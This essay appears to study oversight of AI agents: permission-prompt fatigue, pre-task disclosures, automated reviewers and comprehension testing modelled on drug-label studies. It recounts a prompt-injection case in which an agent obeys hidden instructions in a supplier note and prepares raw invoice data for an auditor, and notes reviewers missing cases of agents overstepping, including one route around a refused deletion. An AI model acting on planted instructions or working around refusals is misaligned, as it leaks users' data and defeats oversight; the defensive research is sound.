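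Anthropic measured the first of these with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it, and the other 86.4% approved it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands when they appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline looks like habituation, but testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the results to promote its automated review, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and didn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

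According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. The Decoder reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often (9% compared with 5%), so some of them may be watching the work instead of approving each step.

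*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted a user in manual mode, and an automated reviewer rejected seven of them. If the reviewer was right, that user would have had to find about one bad request in every hundred.

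### A permitted email with forbidden contents

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the permission prompt leaves out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a November 2026 study, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions hidden in one supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

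The email in that request would give the auditor what the user wanted to withhold, although nothing in the request looks wrong. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. To notice the problem, the user has to connect the attachment with a step the agent took earlier and with the restriction in the original request.

The researchers tested four ways of asking for approval:

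1. A conventional prompt gives a short description of the action.
2. A detailed prompt adds the exact inputs to the tool, such as the file and the recipient.
3. A full log adds the user's original instructions and everything the agent has done, in order of time.
4. A consequence view contains the same facts as the log but organises them around the result.

In the invoice example, the consequence view starts with the user's own words, "summary totals only". Below them, it shows the file's history next to the exact email the agent wants to send. It connects the two with one statement, that the agent made the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. Users can open the events behind this statement, but the view doesn't show whether the email breaks their rule.

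The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 assigned to each interface. Each made 12 decisions about email, documents or purchases, and half of the proposals were harmful. This gave 960 decisions in total:

| | Conventional prompt | Detailed prompt | Full log | Consequence view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approvals | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approvals | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
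| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher means more effort) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the relevant facts. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the conventional prompt, but users took more than twice as long to make each decision and found the work much more demanding.

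The evidence for the last step, from the log to the consequence view, is much weaker. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, the researchers estimated that better organisation reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes zero. The intervals for comprehension and legitimate approvals also include zero. Users decided about five seconds faster with the consequence view, but the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

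The consequence view did no better than the other interface when a violation depended on a connection across several steps. Participants approved seven of 30 such harmful proposals with each interface. A single statement may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

### Did people judge better or just refuse more?

Legitimate approvals also fell slightly with each step, so participants may simply have become more suspicious of everything. *Signal detection theory*, a method psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, can separate these two explanations. Its measure *d′* ("d prime") shows how well people distinguish harmless proposals from harmful ones, regardless of how willing they are to approve in general:

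*d′* = *z*(legitimate approval rate) − *z*(unsafe approval rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who approves 95% of both harmless and harmful proposals has a *d′* of 0, and so does someone who approves 5% of both. For three of the interfaces, the calculation gives:

| | *z* for legitimate approvals | *z* for unsafe approvals | *d′* |
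|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 1.38 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Full log | 1.15 | −0.45 | 1.6 |
| Consequence view | 1.07 | −0.70 | 1.8 |

The rise in *d′* suggests that participants became better at telling unsafe proposals from harmless ones, as well as refusing more. If they had only become stricter, with *d′* unchanged from its first value, cutting approvals of unsafe proposals to 24.2% would have cut approvals of harmless ones to about 71%. Participants using the consequence view approved 85.8% of the harmless proposals.

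These values come from pooled decisions by small groups. Even if each decision is treated as independent, the total rise of about 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly the same size. The step from 1.6 to 1.8 could easily be due to chance.

Real requests are also harmful much less often than those in the study. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful and people behave as they did in the experiment. Users would approve 55 of the harmful requests with the conventional prompt and 24 with the consequence view. But the consequence view would also lead them to refuse about 1,400 harmless requests, compared with 825 for the conventional prompt. That is almost 19 more harmless requests refused for each harmful action prevented. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a bank transfer but makes no sense for renaming a file, so a harness should reserve detailed questions for actions that could do serious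 harm.

### Deciding everything in advance

If people tire of prompts during a task, they could set rules beforehand instead. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the US who didn't work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

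One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the others to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | AI model decided first | Set rules in advance |
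|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts during the day | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Rules written in advance protected people least. After adjustment, the third group, which wrote such rules, blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the first group, which approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The difference from the second group was less certain. The third group saw fewer prompts than the first, but writing the rules took up some of the time saved, so Yan found no reliable difference in total time.

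The main reason is that most of these rules postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then usually approved the action when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 at the time, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is unclear why this group approved so much. People who strongly objected to an action may have chosen "never", leaving the more willing ones to see the prompt. That could explain some of the difference for private messages, but it explains little for the lounge pass, where 31 of 35 people in the group saw the prompt and 61% approved the purchase, compared with 32% and 39% in the other groups. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel they had already been careful. Participants in all three groups reported feeling a high degree of control, so that feeling is weak evidence that they were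 protected.

Decisions made before a task may still be useful despite these results. Yan's participants had to write general rules without knowing what the assistant would do, while a disclosure can describe one particular task. When participants chose "never", the rule worked every time. If everyone had chosen "never" for private information, it would have blocked 36 of the 148 unrequested actions without affecting the assigned tasks. A harness could therefore block access to private data by default and let the user allow it, instead of offering "ask" as an easy middle option.

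The study has some weaknesses. The day was imaginary, and Yan later recruited more people for the rules group only, although the result was similar without them. The experiment also compared three complete designs, so it can't isolate the effect of writing a rule in advance.

### When is an interruption worth it?

A question during the task can also save work if it catches a mistake early. In Zhou, Roy and colleagues' *When Should Users Check?* (2025), eight people first tried existing agents, and seven disliked having to check everything at the end. But one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" if checking each step were necessary.

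The researchers then designed a model to choose the best times for a person to check the work. It weighs the time a check takes against the time they can expect to lose by finding a mistake later and redoing the steps that followed. For each possible starting point, it calculates which next check minimises the total expected time. In a five-step example with unreliable early steps, the model places a check after each early step but none between the last two.

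In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Most runs contained a mistake. Tasks took 13.5% less time on average when people checked at times set by the model (229 seconds) than when they checked only at the end (265 seconds). Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. If the agent misunderstands the request, the mistake comes before the first step, so a disclosure that reveals it could save even more time, though the study didn't test this.

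The best number of checks also depends on how reliable the agent is. For the image task, Zhou and colleagues assumed that each of 12 steps had a 91% chance of success, so an agent would complete the task without a mistake only 32% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure would be 89%, and many of the checks would waste time. The model also includes only time, so a wrong file name and a wrong bank transfer would count as equally serious if both took a minute to correct. Irreversible actions therefore need a separate rule.

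### What developers say they look at

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true figures may be worse, because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

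Scope strongly influenced respondents' decisions. Clear boundaries made 81.3% more willing to grant access, and 67.3% were less willing if a request didn't fit the task. Risk made respondents more attentive, with 76.6% saying they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Reversibility also mattered to one developer interviewed, who was wary of deletions and relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes.

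Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more comfortable granting read-only access. But 61.7% would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 58.9% would never let one access email or other personal information. A "read-only" label could therefore reassure people about access they would refuse if they knew what the agent could read.

Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. In the invoice example, the agent was allowed to email the auditor, but the user never intended to send the raw rows. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone who has clicked "yes" 30 times may only be tired. A user who refuses one action also needs a way to reject the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a folder might try to empty it file by file.

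### Clearer screens can create false confidence

A well-organised screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers that an agent had already produced, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either the agent's steps and screenshots or a version that added a checklist of requirements, the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence.

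Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the improved version, compared with 271 with the basic one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% and 72.9%. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the improved version, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. These results are uncertain because there were so few participants. The interval for the time saving includes no effect, and the one for false confidence only just excludes it.

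The checklist may have contributed to the problem. The researchers based it on the agent's reasoning, so when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. In an earlier test of other designs, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A sensible plan shown before a task could reassure users in the same way, even if the agent is about to carry it out in the wrong folder.

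*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly found that 36 participants who oversaw agents were about equally confident across tasks, although they detected far more defects in some than in others. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect.

The agent's assumptions were among the more useful parts of the improved screen. One participant appreciated learning that the agent had chosen the most common dog breed when several were possible. A disclosure should include such guesses because the user can correct them immediately. For the email clean-up in OpenAI's Model Spec, the line could be "Assumes: 'Old' means more than three months old."

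### The case against disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have argued for years that legally required disclosures fail. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) reviewed evidence from areas such as loans, medical consent and contracts. A disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people notice, understand and use it, which they consider too many steps to succeed reliably. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

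Part of their explanation is that people don't want to make every decision carefully. Disclosures also accumulate. *TMI?*, a review of their book by Bubb (2015), says they count 49 separate disclosure documents at a typical mortgage signing. They argue that simplifying the documents doesn't solve this, because the decisions themselves are complicated. A single interest rate helps a borrower compare similar loans but not decide whether to accept a penalty for repaying early.

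*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015) argues that disclosure can displace better protection, and urges policymakers to decide which problems need real regulation instead. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) similarly argues that companies often rely on users to keep agents safe without giving them the authority or resources to supervise. Users then risk becoming "liability sponges". If an agent deletes a folder, its maker can point to a line the user approved, even if nobody could reasonably have understood it.

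The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Bubb accepts much of their criticism of documents that try to teach people everything relevant to a decision. But some disclosures work by influencing quick, intuitive choices, so Bubb would test which ones help instead of presuming that none do.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is also narrower than their book's title suggests. They object to standard information that the law forces companies to provide, and they don't deny that information can help people decide. A line about 43 particular files and one recipient is specific to the user's task, and the user can change that task immediately by removing a file or closing a folder, whereas a mortgage borrower usually can't rewrite the contract.

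The time spent reading disclosures still adds up. Someone who starts 20 tasks a day and spends 30 seconds on each disclosure will lose ten minutes a day, and will probably stop reading them within a week. This is a good reason to keep disclosures rare and short, and never to use one where a product could prevent the harm instead.

### What limits and defaults can do instead

A sandbox protects people even if they don't read anything. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that low-risk actions within the sandbox should run without interruption, and higher-risk ones should stop for review. In the example by Trębacz and colleagues, this approach removed 93% of the possible questions, so nobody had to review them.

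*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also tested a harness that blocked an action if it seemed to break the user's rules or if too much information was missing. In 120 simulated attacks on each of two small AI models, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. Even with the best interface, participants in the user study approved almost a quarter of harmful proposals. Blocking therefore looks more effective than asking users to approve actions, at least when the harness has complete records of what the agent did.

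Limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox that blocked all email would protect the invoices but also stop the agent from sending the totals to the accountant.

Automatic protection also depends on information about what the user wants. Without the check against the user's own restrictions, the system detected 37.5% of the violations spread over several steps, down from 86.2%, and false alarms rose from about 4% to 12.5%. In an early test, Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

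Users are poor at finding one dangerous command among hundreds, but only they know some of the restrictions a task needs, such as that an auditor should receive only totals. This is the best argument for a short disclosure before the task. If the first screen records such a restriction, the harness can enforce it where possible and show it again when a decision depends on it.

### The first screen, the details and the later questions

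The first screen should show information that could change what the user does before the task starts and would come too late afterwards. Details that help a few users check a line on that screen can go behind a click. The harness should ask the user a new question when a serious decision depends on something that didn't exist or wasn't known at the start.

| Field | First screen | Behind a click | New question during the task |
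|---|---|---|---|
| Data in scope | The folder, the number of files, the version and any guess about what the user meant | The full list of files | A file has changed, or two records fit the request |
| Readable data | Sensitive data the agent can open, and where its text goes | All accessible folders and the rules for them | The agent needs a file outside the agreed folders |
| Side effects | Messages, purchases, deletions, sharing and new files, with firm limits | The tools and each planned file name | The message is ready, a payment has an exact price, or the recipient has changed |
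| Time and cost | A range and the cap | How the provider calculated the range | The task needs more than the cap |
| Limits of cancelling | Effects of this task that the user can't undo | How to undo the others, and until when | A payment is about to become non-refundable |

The agent shouldn't ask any more questions about renaming the 43 invoices, because the owner has agreed to it and can undo it. For reversible actions like this, Yan suggests a short countdown when the user can cancel, followed by an undo option. The owner still needs to approve the finished email separately.

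With Bank and Medical closed by default, the first screen for the invoice task could be:

> Rename the 43 files in Invoices, as saved at 09:12, and create totals.xlsx there. You can undo this.<br>
> Email the totals, and nothing else, to Dana Reyes. You will see the email first. You cannot recall it once it is sent.<br>
> The agent cannot open your other files. It will ask if it needs one. The text it reads goes to the company that runs the model.<br>
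> Nine in ten similar tasks take 4 to 18 minutes and cost $0.40 to $1.45. This one stops at 30 minutes or $2.00.<br>
> Stop prevents new steps, but an email already on its way may still be sent.<br>
> Start / Change / Details

If the agent later prepares the wrong attachment, the prompt can compare it with the restriction the owner has already accepted:

> You agreed to send: Totals only.<br>
> Ready to send to Dana Reyes: report.csv. The agent copied all the rows from 43 invoices into this file.<br>
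> Don't send / Send anyway / Show how the agent made this file

A harness can write the second line only if it tracks data from file to file, as GAAP does. Otherwise, it should show the owner the attachment itself.

Habituation will affect the first screen too if the owner runs the same task every Friday. By the tenth week, the owner will probably press Start without reading and could miss a new recipient. The harness should keep the agreed limits and highlight only what has changed, such as "New this week: The email also goes to tax@reyes.example." If nothing has changed, it can start the task without asking and still show the email before sending it.

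## How can comprehension be tested?

A user who presses Start may have read every line of a disclosure or none of it, and the click looks the same either way. To find out whether a disclosure works, its developer has to test four outcomes separately. For the invoice task, the last line of the first screen was "Stop prevents new steps, but an email already on its way may still be sent." The outcomes for that line are:

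| Outcome | What it means for the line about Stop | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The user noticed the line | They know the screen mentioned Stop | Ask what was on the screen after it has gone |
| The user can repeat it | They can explain the line in their own words | Ask for an explanation |
| The user can predict what will happen | They know the accountant may still get an email after they press Stop | Describe a situation and ask what is true |
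| The user decides accordingly | They check the Sent folder after pressing Stop | Watch what they do |

A user can reach one outcome without the next. For example, someone may remember the line word for word and still expect Stop to withdraw an email sent a minute ago. Clicking Start shows only that the user wanted the task to go ahead, so it measures none of the four outcomes. A feeling of understanding doesn't measure them either, because people can be confident and wrong.

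### What 293 parents agreed to

Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, measured clicks, feelings and knowledge in the same people. They asked 293 US parents of young children to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents viewed the app's privacy policy, took a quiz and decided whether to consent. The policy had the same text for everyone, more than 1,000 words long, but each parent saw it in one of six designs. The quiz had six multiple-choice questions, and the parents couldn't look back at the policy. They needed five correct answers to reach the 80% pass mark.

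| Design | Passed first time | Passed by the end | Said they understood | Median viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | No second try | 81.5% | 10 s |
| Key terms highlighted | 19.1% | No second try | 81.9% | 8 s |
| Highlighting and simple explanations | 20.8% | 35.4% | 86.7% | 39 s |
| Plain text, then seven timed slides | 41.7% | 54.2% | 88.5% | 70 s |
| Six timed pages with highlighting | 30.6% | No second try | 87.8% | 55 s |
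| Six timed pages with highlighting and explanations | 14.5% | 43.6% | 85.5% | 51 s |

The slides had the best first-attempt pass rate, but six designs can be paired in 15 ways, so some differences will look large by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, no design was significantly better than plain text, and the only significant difference was between the slides and the last design in the table. The slides also presented the key terms a second time, so the repetition may have helped more than the format.

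With three of the designs, parents could consent regardless of their score. Of the 110 parents in these groups who scored below the threshold, 97.3% consented, compared with 96.9% of the 32 who passed. The researchers could therefore infer almost nothing about whether a parent had understood the policy from whether they had clicked "agree".

These parents didn't necessarily decide badly, since their decision was hypothetical and someone who knew every term might still have accepted the app. The experiment included no parents who clearly should have refused, so it can't show whether understanding leads to better decisions. A test of an agent's disclosure needs some cases in which users should not start the task.

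Parents' feeling that they understood the terms was almost as poor a sign of comprehension as the click. Of all parents, 85.4% said they understood. In the three designs without a second try, parents said this after seeing the correct answers, so some may have just learned the terms from them. The other three designs allow a fairer comparison because parents were told only which questions they had missed. In these groups, more than 85% felt they understood, but only 35% to 54% had passed, even after a second try.

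The 113 parents who retook the quiz reviewed the policy or the slides first. Of these, 66.4% improved their score, but only 29 passed. They answered the same questions both times, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In total, 84 of the 151 parents in these three groups never passed and therefore couldn't consent. A compulsory quiz like this would be too tedious for someone who starts 20 agent tasks a day. The quiz is better used while developing a disclosure and left out of the finished product.

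Some questions were also much harder than others. On the first attempt, 78.2% of parents correctly identified how to have their child's data deleted, but only 32.4% identified that disputes would end in a binding decision outside court. Guessing among the four answers would have given 25%. A parent could pass the quiz without understanding that they were giving up the right to have a dispute decided in court.

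### What Android users understood in 2012

Before users installed an app, Android phones once showed them a screen much like a pre-execution disclosure. It listed what the app would be able to do, and users could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and interviewed 25 others in person for their 2012 study, *Android Permissions*.

In the interviews, the researchers didn't reveal that they were studying security. They asked people to install a shopping app, waited until the permissions screen had gone and then asked what had been on it. Of the 24 people they could assess, four (17%) had looked at the permissions. Another ten hadn't looked but knew from earlier installations that such a list existed, and the remaining ten (42%) did not know it existed.

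The online survey tested comprehension with three questions about permissions. Only eight of 302 people (3%) answered all three correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones. About half of all answers were at least partly correct, which means many people understood part of a permission but not how far it went.

Headings caused some of the confusion. The permission to call phone numbers appeared under "Services that cost you money", in larger type. Almost as many people thought the app could charge their credit card (32%) as knew that it could make calls (35%). An agent's disclosure could mislead users in the same way if it listed a harmless new file under a large heading such as "Risks".

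The interviewers also asked whether an app on the person's own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. One woman had just asked what the permission for text messages meant and repeated the explanation correctly, but she couldn't use it to predict what her own app could do. The app had this permission, and she still said that it couldn't send messages.

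People found it even harder to draw conclusions from a permission that wasn't on the list. Of the 21 people whose app could not send messages, 11 thought it could, including one with some Android development experience. To answer correctly, they had to know that a separate permission for text messages existed and notice that it was missing. An agent's disclosure should therefore state "The agent cannot delete files" instead of leaving deletion off the list of what it can do.

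Some people also acted on permissions they didn't understand. Five interviewees could describe apps they had rejected because of their permissions, but two of them did very badly when asked to explain permissions. If the researchers had recorded only decisions, these two would have looked like careful, well-informed users.

Android has since moved many sensitive permissions to prompts that appear while an app is running, so these percentages don't describe today's phones. Felt and colleagues' method of testing attention is still useful because it didn't rely on people's own accounts of how careful they were. In the online survey, 57% claimed to have rejected an app over its permissions, while only 20% of those interviewed could give details of a case.

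### How regulators test labels and leaflets

Makers of medicines face a similar problem, because a patient who misunderstands a label may take a dangerous dose. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires companies to test the labels of medicines sold without a prescription. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) advises them to choose the most important messages and set a comprehension target for each before the study begins. The target should be higher if a misunderstanding would do more harm.

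The FDA recommends questions that make people apply the label. One example asks how many teaspoons of a medicine a mother should give an eight-year-old who weighs 52 pounds. Another asks whether a pregnant woman may take it. People have a 50% chance of guessing a yes-or-no answer correctly, so the interviewer should also ask why they chose their answer. Multiple-choice questions should include "I don't know" so people don't feel they have to guess.

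The FDA also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a choice when it is the correct answer, since people may pick it just because it sounds responsible. In a test about an agent, "I would check the Sent folder" would have the same problem, because someone who picked it from a list might never have thought of it on their own.

In the EU, companies must consult patients about the leaflets that come with medicines. The European Commission's 2009 guideline (copy from Kosovo's medicines agency, AKPPM, 2025) describes one way to do this through interviews. At least 90% of participants should find each piece of information, and 90% of those should understand it. This means 81% of participants, or 16 of 20 in practice, should both find and understand it. Croatia's regulator, HALMED, still refers companies to this guideline in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the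 package leaflet* (2026).

Each question has to reach this mark on its own, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose 96% of users correctly answer each of four questions about an agent, but only 56% correctly answer a fifth, about what happens when they press Stop. The average is still 88%, even though 44% of them misunderstand the control they would use in an emergency.

The Commission advises interviewers to word their questions differently from the leaflet, so that people can't find the answer just by matching words. The MHRA, the UK regulator, gives examples of good and bad questions in its *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* (2019). Asking patients what they would do if their legs began to ache after they started the tablets is suitable, but asking them to list four side effects is not, because they could do so without knowing what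 to do about any of them. The MHRA also doesn't want companies to submit each participant's results, since the purpose is to test the leaflet, not the people.

One rule for testing safety signs is particularly useful for agents. IIID's *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* quotes a draft standard from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), under which at least 85% of people should interpret a symbol correctly and at most 5% should make a *critical confusion*, a wrong answer that would lead to harm. An example is taking a sign for "not drinking water" to mean that the water is safe to drink. IIID adds that some messages are very unlikely to reach 85%, however good the symbol is.

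The US standard for safety symbols dropped multiple-choice tests in 2022 because they were outdated, according to In Compliance's *ANSI Z535.3*. People who answer in their own words may reveal a misunderstanding that the test's designer didn't expect, which a multiple-choice test can't detect. The quiz that Ma and colleagues gave to parents had this weakness, although its fixed answers were quicker to mark.

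### Five questions about the invoice task

The developer of the invoice disclosure could ask one question about each field. The questions below refer to the first screen in the previous section, where Dana Reyes is the accountant.

| Field | Question | Right answer | Critical confusion and its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in scope | You corrected one invoice at 09:10 and another at 09:17. Which corrections does this task cover? | Only the first, because it uses the files as saved at 09:12 | "Both." The owner may approve a wrong total. |
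| Readable data | A customer asks who outside your business will receive the text of their invoice. What do you say? | The company that runs the model | "Nobody." The owner makes a false promise. |
| Side effects | Dana needs the totals tonight. You press Start and go home. What happens? | The email waits until I have checked it | "Dana gets the totals." Dana misses the deadline. |
| Time and cost | The cost reaches $2.00 when the agent has renamed 30 files. What happens next? | The task stops and the rest remains undone | "It finishes the other 13." The owner relies on unfinished work. |
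| Limits of cancelling | You press Stop after the email is sent. What is true now? | Dana has the email, and the files keep their new names until I undo that | "Dana won't get the email." The owner doesn't send a correction. |

Some wrong answers do little harm. If a user wrongly thinks the agent can open the Medical folder, the worst likely result is that they try to block access that is already blocked. The developer should count these errors separately from critical confusions.

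Writing the questions can expose weak wording before anyone answers them. On the first screen, the owner reads "You will see the email first", but not that the agent will wait for approval. The owner could reasonably think that the agent will show the email briefly and then send it. "The agent will not send the email until you approve it" would be better.

A session could go like this:

1. The participant gets an ordinary reason to use the agent, such as a deadline for the accounts. The interviewer doesn't mention that the study is about the disclosure.
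2. The participant sees the disclosure and chooses Start, Change or Details.
3. When the screen has gone, the interviewer asks what was on it. This has to come before the other questions because they would give away the contents.
4. The participant answers the five questions from memory, in random order.
5. The interviewer brings the screen back, asks the participant to explain each line and repeats the questions.
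6. Two people sort the answers into right, harmlessly wrong, critical confusion and "don't know". They don't know which version of the disclosure each participant saw.

Steps 4 and 5 distinguish two problems that need different solutions. If most people answer incorrectly from memory but correctly with the screen in front of them, the wording is clear enough but they didn't read or remember it. A shorter screen or a reminder beside the Stop button might help. If they still answer incorrectly while looking at the line, the developer has to rewrite it.

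The Commission recommends piloting the leaflet with three to six people, then revising it and testing it in new rounds with different people. The MHRA asks companies not to reuse participants within six months, because participants get used to where the information is. The same applies to a disclosure, since anyone who has answered the question about Stop once will look for that line the next time.

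### Does the disclosure make the difference?

Unlike most FDA label studies, a test of an agent's disclosure should have a control group, because users already have ideas about how email and Stop buttons work. The control group gets the same task and Start button but no disclosure, then answers the same questions.

Suppose 88 of 100 people who saw the disclosure know that Stop can't recall a sent email. If 40 of 100 people in the control group also know this, many users probably learned this important fact from the disclosure. But if 80 of them know it, the difference is only eight percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 18. People may have learned nothing from the line about sent emails, and the developer could use the space for something else.

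An even stricter test is to change one fact in the disclosure. Half the participants see the usual line, "You cannot recall it once it is sent." The others see "The email waits ten minutes before it leaves, and Stop cancels it during that time." Everyone answers the same question: "You press Stop two minutes after approving the email. Does Dana get it?" The right answer is yes for the first group and no for the second.

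People who rely on what they already know about email will say yes in both groups. If 88 of 100 say yes with the first version and 70 of 100 with the second, only 30 people in the second group are right, even though the first result looks excellent. Changing the fact lowered the share of yes answers by just 18 percentage points. The developer can test the other fields the same way, for example by changing the cap from $2 to $20 or by opening the Medical folder. The agent has to behave as each version describes, or participants who watch it closely will learn not to trust the screen.

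The developer also has to repeat the test after many harmless prompts, because habituation can lead users to overlook even a clear line. Participants could each start 40 similar tasks, one of which sends the email to a new recipient. This would be the third task for a randomly chosen half of the participants and the 33rd for the rest. If 60% notice the new recipient in the third task but only 20% in the 33rd, the wording is not the main problem. Random assignment avoids the problem in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, where haste could be mistaken for habituation.

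### Do people decide correctly?

The FDA treats decisions as a separate subject and warns that comprehension results don't predict behaviour. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) explains how to test whether people can tell if a medicine is suitable for them. It sorts participants into four groups, which also work for an agent:

| | Pressing Start is right | Pressing Start is wrong |
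|---|---|---|
| The user presses Start | Correct (A) | Incorrect (B) |
| The user changes or cancels the task | Incorrect (C) | Correct (D) |

The unsafe approval rate is B/(B + D), and the legitimate approval rate is A/(A + C). A single figure for all correct decisions can be misleading. Suppose 200 business owners test the invoice disclosure, and 20 of them should not press Start because they have promised their customers never to pass invoices to an outside company. If all 200 press it, 90% have made the right decision, even though the disclosure stopped none of the 20 people it was supposed to warn.

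The FDA therefore recommends including extra people who should not take the medicine, where necessary. In a test of an agent, the developer can give a random half of the participants a reason to refuse, such as the promise to customers. The other half can safely press Start, so their choices show whether the disclosure also deters people from harmless tasks.

Good comprehension doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, users of the consequence view had the best comprehension scores but still approved almost a quarter of the harmful proposals. A user may understand that an email will go to an auditor without thinking about whether it should. The FDA also allows for people who knowingly depart from a label for a sensible reason, such as someone who will reach the minimum age within a month. Interviewers should therefore ask why a participant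 pressed Start before counting the decision as a mistake.

### Is 88 out of 100 good enough?

A result of 88 correct answers out of 100 comes from one group of people, and another group would probably give a slightly different figure. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible values for the share of all such users who would answer correctly. If *p* is the share in the sample, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are:

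(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.88 and *n* = 100, the middle of the interval is 0.866 and each end is 0.064 away from it, so the interval runs from about 80% to 93%. A simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a similar result here but fails when *p* is close to 0 or 1. If nobody out of 100 makes a certain mistake, the simpler formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the mistake were impossible, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

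The FDA counts a study as a success only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above the target. With a target of 85%, 88 correct answers out of 100 would fail, because the true share could plausibly be as low as 80%. At least 92 of the 100 people would have to answer correctly.

A larger sample makes the interval narrower, but getting a mediocre disclosure to pass this way takes many participants. If 88% of all users would understand a line, the developer would need about 1,050 participants for an 80% chance of passing the test. If better wording raised that share to 95%, about 80 would be enough. But five independent questions that each have an 80% chance of passing would all pass only about a third of the time, so a test that requires every question to pass needs more participants.

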